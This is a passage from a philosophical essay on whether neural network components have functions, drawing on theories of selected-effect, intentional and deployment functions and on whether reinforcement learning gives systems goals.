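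A product that most people use for something other than its original purpose is another test. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, discuss WD-40, which its makers developed to displace water from machine parts but many people use to lubricate things and remove rust. For an intentionalist, whether lubrication is one of its functions depends on whose intentions count. On the use-plan theory, lubrication can be a function relative to a plan that users have worked out and passed on. Grzankowski et al. say that WD-40 is still "just a water displacer", because they see little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better.

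Their verdict seems too strict. On a modern-history theory, the product's function depends on why the company still makes it. If that is partly because people buy it to loosen hinges, then lubrication helps explain why the old formula persists, even if nobody has changed an ingredient.

### Components that nobody planned

Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, observes that engineers assume that the artifacts they make, and all the components, have technical functions. This is a safe assumption about a bicycle, because somebody chose the chain for a reason. The developers of a network choose how many attention heads it has, but they don't choose what each head does.

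The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as something a person intentionally made for a purpose by modifying materials. This excludes by-products such as the shavings from a wood carving. A whole network meets the definition, but it is less clear whether a circuit inside it does. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, a path worn by people walking between a kitchen and a vegetable garden. Nobody set out to make the path, though it could be identical to one made on purpose, and it is hard to say whether noticing and approving of it would make it an artifact. Developers often keep a useful circuit without even noticing it.

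The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions that derive from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that disagrees with him, his reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

One unit in Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit distinguishes single from double quotation marks. To intend this, an engineer would have to believe that the model will contain a part that does it. The researchers found the unit only by examining the trained model. They wanted the model to predict Python code well, but this is not an intention about the unit, just as a breeder who wants fast horses need not intend anything about an enzyme in the horses' muscles. The use-plan theory is even harder to satisfy,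 because it also requires such beliefs to be justified.

This argument doesn't rule out selected-effect or causal-role functions, and it can stop applying to a component later. For example, if an engineer builds an alarm that reads one of Marks and Tegmark's directions for true and false statements, the direction then has a function that derives from the engineer's intention, whatever it did during training.

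Eaton thinks makers are usually reliable guides to what their products are for, because they select for a particular performance and know what it is. This reason may not hold for neural networks. Developers choose a loss and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it, so developers can select for something without knowing what it is.

### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that engineers are ignorant of components but argues that their intentions can give components functions indirectly. On its account, an AI system has a deployment function to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. A component then has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function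 by doing F, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component.

The abstract compares this with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

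The example is a good reason to think that a part can have a function even if people don't know about the part. But it doesn't favour deployment functions over selected-effect functions. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because their earlier harbour walls had lasted, the minerals' effect also explains why people went on making the concrete. The theories differ only about the first wall, where the minerals did what the builders needed but had no history of success.

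Deployment functions are meant to allow for malfunction, unlike Cummins's causal-role functions. According to the abstract, the system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning, not merely playing a different role. On this account, a component misrepresents if it has the deployment function of carrying some information but fails to carry it.

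But by the abstract's definition, a component has a deployment function only if it contributes something, so a component that contributes nothing has no function that it could fail to perform. Artiga makes this objection to Cummins. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong date while two of its attention heads are idle. One head normally copies dates from the user's question, and the other never does anything. We can tell from the chatbot's purpose that something has gone wrong, but to identify the first head as the faulty one, we need to know what it does on other occasions.

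The first head usually works, so its usual contribution can serve as the standard, and many errors in deployed models can probably be treated the same way. The account has more trouble with a part that has never worked, because the part has no usual contribution. A selected-effect theorist can still appeal to what the part's ancestors did, and an intentionalist can appeal to the designer's plan, if there was one.

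Another difficulty is that different people want different things from the same system. A company might deploy a chatbot that is supposed to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, while a fraudster uses it to write them. The chatbot then has two conflicting deployment functions. A component that produces refusals serves the company's purpose but obstructs the fraudster's, so its failure is a malfunction only relative to the company's purpose. This may be acceptable for tools, which can have several uses, but if functions also determine content, what the component represents could depend on who is using the chatbot.

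### Does interpretability need history?

The abstract's main reason for preferring deployment functions is that they suit the goals of interpretability researchers. These researchers ascribe contents to a model's internal states in order to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. The abstract calls these concerns "largely ahistorical" because researchers judge a component by what it contributes to the tasks people use the model for now.

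Researchers' descriptions of their own methods partly support this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers break a network into components and try to identify what each one does. Others start with a concept that the network might use and look for a component that corresponds to it. Both can work with only a finished network and some inputs.

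Eaton imagines a Martian archaeologist who, after an explosion has destroyed most human artifacts, finds two almost identical objects in places far apart. By analysing their materials, she can rule out trousers and tyres, but she can't find out what the objects are for, or even whether they are whole or broken. Interpretability researchers are better off, because they can run a network as often as they like and see what each part does. But like the archaeologist, they can't tell from the network alone what it is supposed to do.

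A network's training history becomes more useful when conditions change. *Stop comparing spells*, a paper on methods in medicine, describes several such cases. John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays were instead identifying which hospital had taken the picture. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it was trained to predict health care costs as a substitute for patients' needs. These findings concern whole models, not particular components, but in Obermeyer's case the difference between the training target and the intended use explains the failure.

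In an invented example, a network learns to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of two hospitals. At hospital A, 30% of patients have pneumonia, compared with 1% at hospital B. Each hospital prints its own mark on its films, and one unit in the network activates when it detects A's mark. Without A's mark or any other evidence, the network gives a film a score of −4.60, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. A's mark adds 3.75, raising the score to −0.85 and the probability to 30%. This increase lowered the loss during training because the mark was evidence of pneumonia.

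The developers then sell the network to hospital C, which uses the same mark as A, but only 1% of C's patients have pneumonia. The network gives every film with no other evidence a probability of 30%. The unit makes the diagnoses at C worse, so it doesn't serve C's purpose in using the network, and on the abstract's definition it has no deployment function there. It still responds to the mark, as it did when it lowered the loss. A researcher who knows this trained role can predict the failure at C, and trouble at any other hospital where A's mark doesn't go with a high rate of pneumonia.

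A researcher who knows nothing about the training could discover the same sensitivity by pasting A's mark onto films from B and watching the scores rise. But there are far too many possible tests to run them all, and a researcher who knows the training data can use it to choose which ones to try.

The abstract is right that researchers can often make predictions without knowing a component's history, but this doesn't favour deployment functions in particular. A researcher can predict the errors at C from the fact that the unit responds to A's mark and raises the score. That is the unit's causal role in producing the score, and the researcher can describe it without mentioning training or the hospital's purpose. The researcher needs the purpose only to say that the resulting scores are bad.

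### From wallpaper cleaner to toy

Manufacturers originally sold Play-Doh as a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the makers sold it as a toy, added colours and produced moulds for it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that Play-Doh's function changed because both its use and its development changed, whereas WD-40 kept its original function because only its use changed.

Grzankowski and colleagues apply this to the claim that language models are "just next token predictors". Training adjusted how the models process numbers so that they predict text, which makes them more than mere number processors. Fine-tuning then adjusted them again to answer questions, give advice or produce medical reports. They conclude that language models resemble Play-Doh more than WD-40 and are more than next-token predictors.

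The comparison isn't exact, because Play-Doh is no longer a wallpaper cleaner, whereas a fine-tuned model is supposed to have gained a function while keeping the old one. Whether it does depends on how developers fine-tune it. The usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier model helps to preserve its predictions of likely text. If developers trained the model for long enough without such a penalty or any more ordinary text, predicting text would no longer explain why its components persist. On a modern-history theory, those components would then lose that function.

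Fine-tuning can also leave a component unchanged. Training might have preserved it because it helped produce good answers, or there might have been too little training to alter it. Researchers could test this by slightly damaging the component before fine-tuning. If training then repaired it, this would be evidence that the new objective was maintaining it. Similarly, the company that makes WD-40 may have kept the formula unchanged because it lubricates well or simply because it had no reason to change it.

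How people use a model can also become part of the training history. Developers may fine-tune the next version on users' ratings, so what people use one version for affects which components survive in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of overlap with the anthropologist Dan Sperber's example of seedless grapes. People grow the grapes because they like to eat them, which also propagates the vine, so attracting people is useful to both the people and the plant. Similarly, a component that produces helpful answers can have a deployment function now and acquire the matching selected-effect function in later versions.

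Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling models next-token predictors leaves too much unexplained. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first is good at identifying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. But adding that they learned to predict different texts explains much of it.

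The paper draws a parallel with biologists who hold that natural selection acts only on genes. David Hull replied that genes pass on copies of themselves, but organisms and other things that interact with the world determine which genes succeed. Similarly, a language model builds its text one token at a time, but the sentences and paragraphs have their own organisation, which the model has to learn. This is a good argument for describing models at more than one level. It doesn't show that their function has changed, since pre-training could select a component for tracking paragraph structure simply because this helps predict the next token.

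### A false answer in a compressed file

Suppose developers pre-train a model on text, fine-tune it to answer truthfully and release it, and somebody uses it to compress files. A compressor can use shorter codes for tokens to which the model assigns higher probabilities. A token with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes about one bit and a token with probability 0.125 takes about three. The recipient runs the same model to decode the file.

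One file contains an old quiz that gives the false answer "yes" to the question of whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. As in the earlier example, 80% of the relevant pre-training texts give the same answer. Fine-tuning with careful raters strengthened a component that makes popular myths less probable. The component stays inactive on this quiz, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, so the compressor stores the word in about 0.32 bits. If the component had been active and reduced the probability to 0.01, the word would have taken about 6.64 bits.

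| Source of the function | Is the false answer a malfunction? | Is the component's inactivity a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training history | No; "yes" was the likely continuation | No; it did not yet have the function of suppressing myths |
| Fine-tuning history | Yes, if the function covers questions inside files | Yes, on the same condition |
| Deployment function from the user's purpose | No; it makes the file smaller | No; activity would have made the file larger |
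| Deployment function from the developers' purpose | Yes, if they designed the model to be truthful in all its uses | Yes, on the same condition |
| Causal role in compressing the file | No; this account has no place for malfunction | No; it has no role here |

The condition on fine-tuning matters because the examples may all have been questions from users. In that case, a quiz inside a file might fall outside the component's function, much as very long lists may fall outside the function of Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit. Deployment needs two rows because the abstract's definition includes both what people design a system for and what they use it for.

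If the quiz had contained the correct answer, "no", the model's preference for "yes" would have made the compressed file larger. "No" takes about 2.32 bits when the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.01 bits at 0.99. This would hardly be a malfunction of the compressor, since the recipient would still recover the file exactly and every compressor does badly on some words.

These verdicts are compatible, because the same event can be a failure relative to one function and a success relative to another. They conflict when they are used to determine what the component represents. If only the current user's purpose counts, the component doesn't have the function of tracking the truth while the model compresses files, but an identical copy that answers questions on another computer does. On a selected-effect theory, both copies have that function, because both descend from the model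 that the careful raters helped to train.

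## Whether functions set by a chosen loss differ in status from biological ones

In the last example, careful raters gave a component the function of suppressing myths because developers wanted true answers, whereas hearts acquired the function of pumping blood without anyone intending it. Someone could therefore accept that training gives components selected-effect functions and still attribute those functions to the developers' intentions.

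The underlying contrast goes back to Aristotle, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while the products of craft have theirs in the craftsperson. Readers of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post made a similar point about language models. One objected that meaning enters a model from outside, through the people who write its training text, set its targets and interpret its output. Another compared language models to the simple controllers that engineers tune to hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. In both cases, he wrote, "it is the human being that judges the success".

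As an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. People choose the loss.
2. The loss determines which components training retains.
3. If someone chose the standard that a function has to meet, the function belongs to that person.
4. Natural selection has no chooser.
5. So the functions of a network's components are borrowed from people, and the functions of organs are not borrowed from anyone.

### Choosers in training and in nature

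Premise 1 is true of most training runs, but not all. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were fine-tuning a language model on human ratings when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so training now favoured it, and by the next morning the model wrote nothing else. Nobody had chosen that standard. One could reply that the researchers chose the ratings and wrote the code, but this would attribute the function of producing explicit text to people who were trying to prevent it.

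Premise 2 is false if "loss" means only the formula, because what training retains also depends on the data, the starting weights and the weight decay. Gao and colleagues' cross-entropy loss would be very unlikely to have produced a circuit for counting nested brackets if they had trained the model on novels. A defender can widen the premise to cover everything people decide about a training run, which makes it nearly true but weakens premise 3. The developers of the wolf classifier chose 1,000 photographs that made a snow detector useful, but they did not choose snow detection as a standard.

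Premise 4 needs a qualification, because animals make choices that affect evolution. On Darwin's account, peacocks have long trains because peahens preferred to mate with males that had them. The peahens' preference set the standard, but the train's function doesn't belong to the peahens. A defender can answer that a peahen chooses a mate without intending to affect how trains evolve, whereas a developer chooses a loss in order to shape a network. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on developers' intentions, which rarely concern particular components.

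People sometimes set the conditions of natural selection deliberately, too. In an experiment published in 2006, Jonathan Losos and colleagues released a predatory lizard on small islands in the Bahamas. Among the smaller lizards there, those with longer legs survived better at first, presumably because they ran faster. If their descendants inherited longer legs for this reason, the function of the extra length would be to escape predators. The researchers chose the predator that determined which lizards survived, but serving the researchers would be no part of that function. The legs would have had the same function if the predator had reached the islands on a drifting log.

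### A loss drawn at random

Similarly, suppose two laboratories start with the same one-weight network, which has a weight of 0.5 and receives an input of 2. In the first, an engineer wants an output of 3 and chooses the squared error from 3 as the loss. In the second, nobody cares what the network learns, and a machine happens to draw the same loss at random from a list of a million formulas. The weight takes the same steps in both and ends up close to 1.5.

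Unlike the networks discussed earlier, which had the same weights but different histories, these two networks have the same history at every step. Each component had the same effect on the loss in both runs and persisted for the same reason. Selected-effect theories base functions only on such facts, so under them the components have the same functions in both laboratories. An intentionalist will say that only the engineer's network has the function of producing 3, but that claim is about the whole network, not its components.

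Somebody wrote the list of formulas used in the second laboratory, so one might object that the laboratory isn't free of human choices. But a fault in a memory chip could have changed one of those formulas into the squared error, and then nobody would have written the squared error down.

A better objection is that the engineer's wishes help to explain the first network. If the engineer had wanted 4, the loss would have been different and the weight would have ended up near 2. In the second laboratory, nothing depended on what anyone wanted. The standard came from different sources in the two cases, but the weight meets the same standard in both and can fail to meet it in the same ways.

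Premise 3 may still be true in some weaker sense, since "belongs to" and "borrowed" are vague. A function might count as borrowed if it exists only because somebody ascribes it, if it derives from the functions or purposes of something else, or if it serves someone else's good. A function can be borrowed in one of these senses but not another. For example, a dairy cow's udder has the function of producing milk whatever anyone thinks about it, but on a modern farm most of the benefit goes to the farmer.

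### Searle on screwdrivers and hearts

John Searle thinks that all functions are ascribed. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he distinguishes features that things have independently of us from features that exist only relative to observers and users. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever we think, but it is a screwdriver only because people make it, use it or regard it as one.

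Searle applies this to organs as well. It is a fact that the heart pumps blood and that this helps the animal survive. Calling pumping the heart's *function* adds, in his view, that survival is valuable. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. Biologists discover functions, but only because they already take survival and reproduction as the standard.

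If Searle is right, the conclusion of the numbered argument is false, because the heart's function depends on observers just as much as the bracket circuit's does. He still separates people from machines, but on the basis of consciousness. He thinks conscious beings have states that are about things independently of any observer, and that unconscious states can be about things only if they could become conscious.

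He gives several reasons for rejecting historical definitions like Wright's and Millikan's. One is that the heart would still have the function of pumping if every theory about how hearts came to exist were false. Millikan's comparison with water and H2O is meant to answer such objections. Another is that colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't, so a historical theory seems to imply that the function of colds is to spread germs. A selected-effect theorist can reply that viruses, unlike colds, are copied from ancestors. Some trait of the virus may well have the function of spreading it, which sounds wrong only if one expects a function to benefit the patient.

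Searle also objects that history doesn't explain why a failing heart is a *bad* heart. He is right, but most selected-effect theorists claim only that history supplies a standard, not that anyone should care whether a thing meets it. Similarly, the history of Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit may determine whether an error counts as a malfunction, but whether the error matters depends on who needs the brackets.

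*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, a paper in the philosophy of technology, rejects Searle's view even for screwdrivers, calling the claim that being an artifact is relative to observers "either false or trivial". A screwdriver's makers shaped it on purpose and intended it to turn screws. These are facts about what happened, and they would still be true if everybody forgot what screwdrivers were for.

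Choosing a loss therefore makes no difference to whether a component's function is real or ascribed. If past selection is enough to make a function real, a component that training selected has a real function, as the heart does. If Searle is right that functions are always ascribed, neither has a real function.

### Dennett's coin detector

Daniel Dennett argues against the other half of the conclusion, that what evolution gave us is not borrowed. His essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) is mainly about meaning, but he thinks that if either meaning or function is borrowed, both are. He begins with the "two-bitser", a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, Q, and so does a good enough fake. Nothing in the device's physics makes accepting the fake a mistake. The device counts as a detector of quarters, rather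 than of quarters-or-fakes, because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

Suppose somebody ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard machine accepts both, but a US quarter counts as a fake there. If the local Pepsi franchise selected the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, then state Q means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin onwards. If the device arrived by accident, state Q means nothing when the device first accepts a quarter-balboa, and it gets its new meaning only after somebody notices that the device is useful, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

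Philosophers such as Fodor and Searle would agree about the drinks machine but deny that human thoughts are like this. Dennett answers with a thought experiment. You want to see the 25th century, so you hibernate until 2401 inside a robot that has to protect you. You can't foresee four centuries of dangers, so you build it to find its own energy, make its own plans and bargain with other robots. It may begin projects that last a hundred years, or another robot may persuade it to abandon you. If artifacts have only borrowed meaning, everything this robot "thinks" has only borrowed meaning too.

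But Dennett argues that people are in the robot's position. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. People have since taken up projects that do nothing for their genes, much as the robot might abandon its owner. So if the robot's meanings are borrowed, ours are borrowed from natural selection. The borrowing stops there, because natural selection has no thoughts or plans that its products could inherit meaning from.

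Dennett holds that if two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right, and that this applies to human thoughts as much as to the drinks machine. People who think they know exactly what they mean will find this hard to accept. However, one can accept the comparison with the robot and still hold, as Millikan does, that history determines far more than Dennett allows.

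Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, denies that the two cases are alike. He argues that a feature isn't derived just because something external helps to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his care. A function is derived only if the external source is sufficient to explain it. A programmer's plan is sufficient to explain what a program is for, but explaining what your heart is for takes more than past selection, because one also has to say what makes your heart the same type of thing as your ancestors' hearts.

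Nanay argues that one can't say this without circularity. For example, an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg belong to one line of descent but are different types of limb because selection changed what they were for. Neander and Rosenberg tried to answer this worry, so Nanay's objection may not defeat Dennett's position.

However, the components of a trained network unexpectedly fail Nanay's test for having a derived function, which a line of hand-written code passes. Gao and colleagues' plan for their model isn't sufficient to explain why one unit has the function of telling single quotation marks from double ones, since a run with different starting weights might have divided tasks among the units differently.

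### Learned states in brains and networks

Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, held a view that fits trained networks better than built ones. In a letter that Dennett quotes, he wrote that people could create an artifact that acquired original meaning, but not one that had it from the start. On his view, whatever engineers provide in advance has only assigned functions, but once the machine learns from its surroundings, its states can acquire functions that nobody assigned. Dretske was thinking of the survival robot and didn't discuss machines that learn by reducing a loss somebody wrote down.

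Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and a later period, when it can be wrong. Animal learning has no such clear end. Network training has something closer to one, because developers stop training and fix the weights, though they may start again with fine-tuning. Dennett objected that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give states original functions, evolution should be able to give them to innate states, such as those that lead a newly hatched cuckoo to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This is a reason to recognise more original functions than Dretske did, but not to deny them to machines that learn.

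Millikan's derived proper functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it, make the comparison between learning and training more exact. When a honeybee learns that blue flowers have nectar, its brain acquires a new state that it didn't inherit. The state gets its function from the bee's learning mechanism, which natural selection shaped. A network component gets its function from a training program in the same way. What the bee has learned still belongs to the bee, so a network component's function isn't somebody else's just because it is derived.

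Millikan's theory also explains why drawing the loss at random changes so little. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching any carpet the animal sits on, and a training program likewise has the function of lowering whatever loss it is given, even one that a machine drew from a list. In the first laboratory, the engineer's intention to get an output of 3 adds one more derived function. The functions derived from the program and from people's intentions usually coincide, but in the run with the reversed reward, the model performed the function derived from the program and failed to do what the researchers intended.

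A heart differs from a network component in that natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, whereas the component gets its function through a program. But much of what an animal knows is like the component in this respect.

The explanation of a network's functions also has more steps than the explanation of the bee's, and it includes people's intentions. This is compatible with Millikan's theory as long as selection also explains those intentions. But a network trained on human labels can't serve as an example of meaning arising without minds, because minds supplied part of the standard it was trained to meet.

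### Whose good a function serves

The difference that best survives these objections concerns benefit. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start from things that keep themselves going. A candle flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, so it helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. They call a loop of this kind "closure". The flame has no functional parts, because everything in it contributes in the same way, by producing the one flame. A living thing produces many different parts that keep it going in different ways. On this account, a trait has a function if

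- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system that contains it,
- that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and
- the organisation produces distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart pumps blood, which keeps alive the body that keeps the heart alive. An organ need not be indispensable to have a function, since an animal can sometimes survive losing one by changing how its body works. This loop also sets the standard for success, because a body that stopped maintaining itself would cease to exist. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on this approach, points out that its defenders often trace the idea to Kant, who wrote in 1790 of an "organised and self-organising being".

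A component that lowers the loss need not help its network survive. Suppose researchers want to know how many training steps a network needs to reach a loss of 2, and they delete each network once it reaches that loss. The better a network's components work, the sooner the network is deleted. Each component still has its selected-effect function, because it persisted during the run by lowering the loss.

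During training, the parts of a network sometimes maintain each other. In a path through two weights, for example, if one weight were held at zero, weight decay would gradually shrink the other. But the updates come from a training program that the network neither produces nor keeps running. After training, the weights are fixed, so they don't decay and need no maintenance.

A model in use may come closer to closure. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, describes how a footpath lasts because it attracts walkers, whose feet keep it clear, though none of them means to maintain it. A popular chatbot can last in a similar way if its users bring in the money that pays for its computers. A component that makes its answers useful then helps keep the model in existence. But the company maintains the model, so the self-maintaining system, if there is one, is the company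 and its models together. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological*, allow that symbioses and ecosystems might achieve closure, but consider it "highly unlikely" outside biology. Mossio and colleagues thought their account would probably cover artifacts too, but left that for later work.

Organisational accounts also have problems. Garson objects that closure is so easy to achieve that many simple, lifeless systems have it. Reproductive organs are also hard for these accounts to explain, since they do little to keep the organism alive. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by treating parents and offspring as stages of one organisation that reproduction maintains. This is reasonable, but it makes the benefit to the individual less important.

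Selected effects can harm the animal that has them. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t-haplotype. A male with one copy passes it on to 90% or more of his young, instead of half, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Young that inherit two copies usually die before birth or, if they are male, are sterile. Selection favours the t-haplotype for disabling sperm, but this doesn't benefit the mice. So in animals, as in networks, something can have a function without benefiting its bearer. Function and benefit usually go together in animals, because a trait that keeps an animal alive also tends to help it reproduce. In a network, a lower loss affects survival only through what people decide to do with the network.

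### Do artifacts have interests?

John Basl and Ronald Sandler reached a different conclusion about benefit in a 2013 paper on organisms that people design and build. A drought seems to be bad for a tree even though the tree has no feelings. Basl and Sandler explain this by saying that selection has given the tree's parts ends, and that whatever defeats those ends is bad for the tree. They argue that if a history of selection is enough, there is no reason to exclude organisms built in a laboratory. There is also no good reason to exclude ordinary artifacts, whose parts are likewise there because of what they do. Basl and Sandler accept this as a drawback of the view. Applied to networks, the argument implies that disabling the quotation circuit would be bad for the model as well as for its users.

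One reply is that an artifact's ends come from its makers and so are not its own. Basl and Sandler can answer that the origin of an end doesn't determine whose end it is. If it did, a crop that people bred for its large seeds would be no worse off when disease stopped it from producing them. The two laboratories support this answer, since the same weights met the same standard whether or not anyone had chosen that standard.

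Another reply is that selected effects are the wrong basis for interests. For this reason, some philosophers, including Sune Holm, have turned to organisational accounts, on which a can opener has no interests because it does nothing to maintain itself. The t-haplotype also counts against any simple version of Basl and Sandler's argument. A drug that disabled it would defeat an end that selection had given to a part of the mouse, but it would not be bad for the mouse. Basl and Sandler would need to explain which of the parts' ends count towards the good of the whole, and it is hard to see how they could do this for a network without mentioning either the network's survival or its users.

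Basl later used the argument in the opposite direction. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), he argues that if can openers have interests in this sense, then having such interests isn't enough to make anything, including a plant, matter morally.

For now, the components of networks mostly benefit people, and on this point the numbered argument is close to the truth. But this isn't because people chose the loss. A network trained on a loss that a machine drew at random might benefit nobody. And an engineer could choose a loss that rewards a robot for charging its own battery and replacing its worn parts. The components that training retained would then help maintain the robot.

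## Whether training gives a system goals

A robot trained to charge its own battery might cross a room to reach a socket, going round a chair in its way. We would naturally say that the robot is trying to reach the socket. A heart also does what selection favoured it for, but it isn't trying to do anything.

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) treats functions and goals as two ways of being subject to a standard. A heart can fail because it has a function, whereas a glacier affects its surroundings but can't succeed or fail. The heart still has no goals. An agent does, and its goals set standards for what the whole system does. Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action and thinks a system gets goals from a particular kind of learning history.

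### A lamp and a lever

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) asks how the meaning of an inner state can affect what an animal does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing has no effect on the glass. Brain states might likewise cause movements through their physical properties alone, regardless of what they mean.

Dretske argues that learning gives content a role in explaining behavior. Suppose a rat is in a box with a lamp and a lever, and pressing the lever releases food only while the lamp is on. Seeing the light puts the rat's visual system into a state, R. At first, R has no special connection to pressing the lever. The rat presses it at random times, but gets food only when it presses while in state R. The food strengthens a link from R to pressing, and eventually the rat presses whenever the lamp comes on.

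The rat presses at this moment because the lamp came on and caused R. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. R causes pressing and not, say, grooming because R indicated the light, and pressing in the light brought food. He calls this the structuring cause. If R had instead indicated the hum of a fan that ran at random times, the link between R and pressing would not have formed. So what R indicates helps to explain the rat's behaviour, and R acquires the function of indicating the light. The rat's desire for food also has a role because it makes food rewarding, and a rat that had just eaten would have had little reason to learn.

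Butlin restates the theory as three conditions on an action:

- Some type of inner state, R, correlates with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in state R.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Both have inner states that correlate with something and cause an output, but neither learned the connection. Here too, Dennett objected that evolution could play the same role as learning. Butlin grants that the requirement needs more defence and suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew.

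### Giving up a point now

Butlin himself objects that the theory counts too many systems as having goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activations came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training kept the weights that led from the pattern to the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

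AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture it gets next. Its training also supplies the right answer for each picture, so each answer matters only for its own picture. In reinforcement learning, an output usually changes the situation, the feedback is only a number rather than the right answer, and success depends on the whole episode. A system may have to accept less reward now to reach a situation that offers more later.

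Butlin's main example is DQN, a DeepMind system from 2015 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves that estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

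A simple example is a game that starts at a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the game. Going right earns nothing but leads to a room with a lever, and pressing the lever earns 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. The first time the system goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for going right doesn't change. Pressing the lever then raises the estimate for pressing to 5. The next time the system goes right, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for going right rises to 2.25. The estimate for going left can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers to go right, although that step has never earned a point.

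Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning. This process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a kind of feedback over whole episodes. He holds that a system has goals if and only if it is an agent in this sense.

Systems that learn a model of their environment and use it to look ahead also qualify as agents, as do systems that play many games to the end and average the total rewards that followed each choice. A planner whose programmers supplied the whole model doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. A network with random weights isn't an agent, but it gradually becomes one as learning explains more of its outputs, and it remains one after its developers fix the weights. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent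 at first.

### Copying an expert

Suppose developers record thousands of games played by the system that learned to go right, then use supervised learning to train another network to predict its choices. This imitator also goes right at the fork and presses the lever. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training compared each choice with the recorded one and never took account of where the choice led. The lever's value explains why the recordings contain right turns, but the imitator's learning process was not sensitive to that value.

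The two systems would come to behave differently if the lever stopped giving points while training continued. The original system would eventually turn left for its single point, whereas the imitator would keep turning right for as long as the recordings showed right turns. The imitator's components have the function of matching the recordings, much as the distilled network's components had the function of agreeing with a teacher that mistook huskies for wolves.

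Some writers on AI judge wanting by behaviour alone. A 2023 forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that the more a system depends on making long-term plans and revising them when obstacles appear, the more consistently it steers towards particular outcomes. By that standard, an imitator that handles surprises as well as the original wants the same things. This standard may be more useful for predicting what a system will do, but it doesn't explain why the system does it.

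Models trained by imitation can also learn more than a list of choices. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes training a transformer to simulate the loop of actions, situations and rewards, and then using it to act. In algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, a transformer learns to predict the actions in entire learning histories, from unskilled early attempts to skilled later ones. It can then improve at a new task without any change to its weights. Butlin notes in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, that such a transformer can link rewards with earlier observations and actions, and that this affects what it does next.

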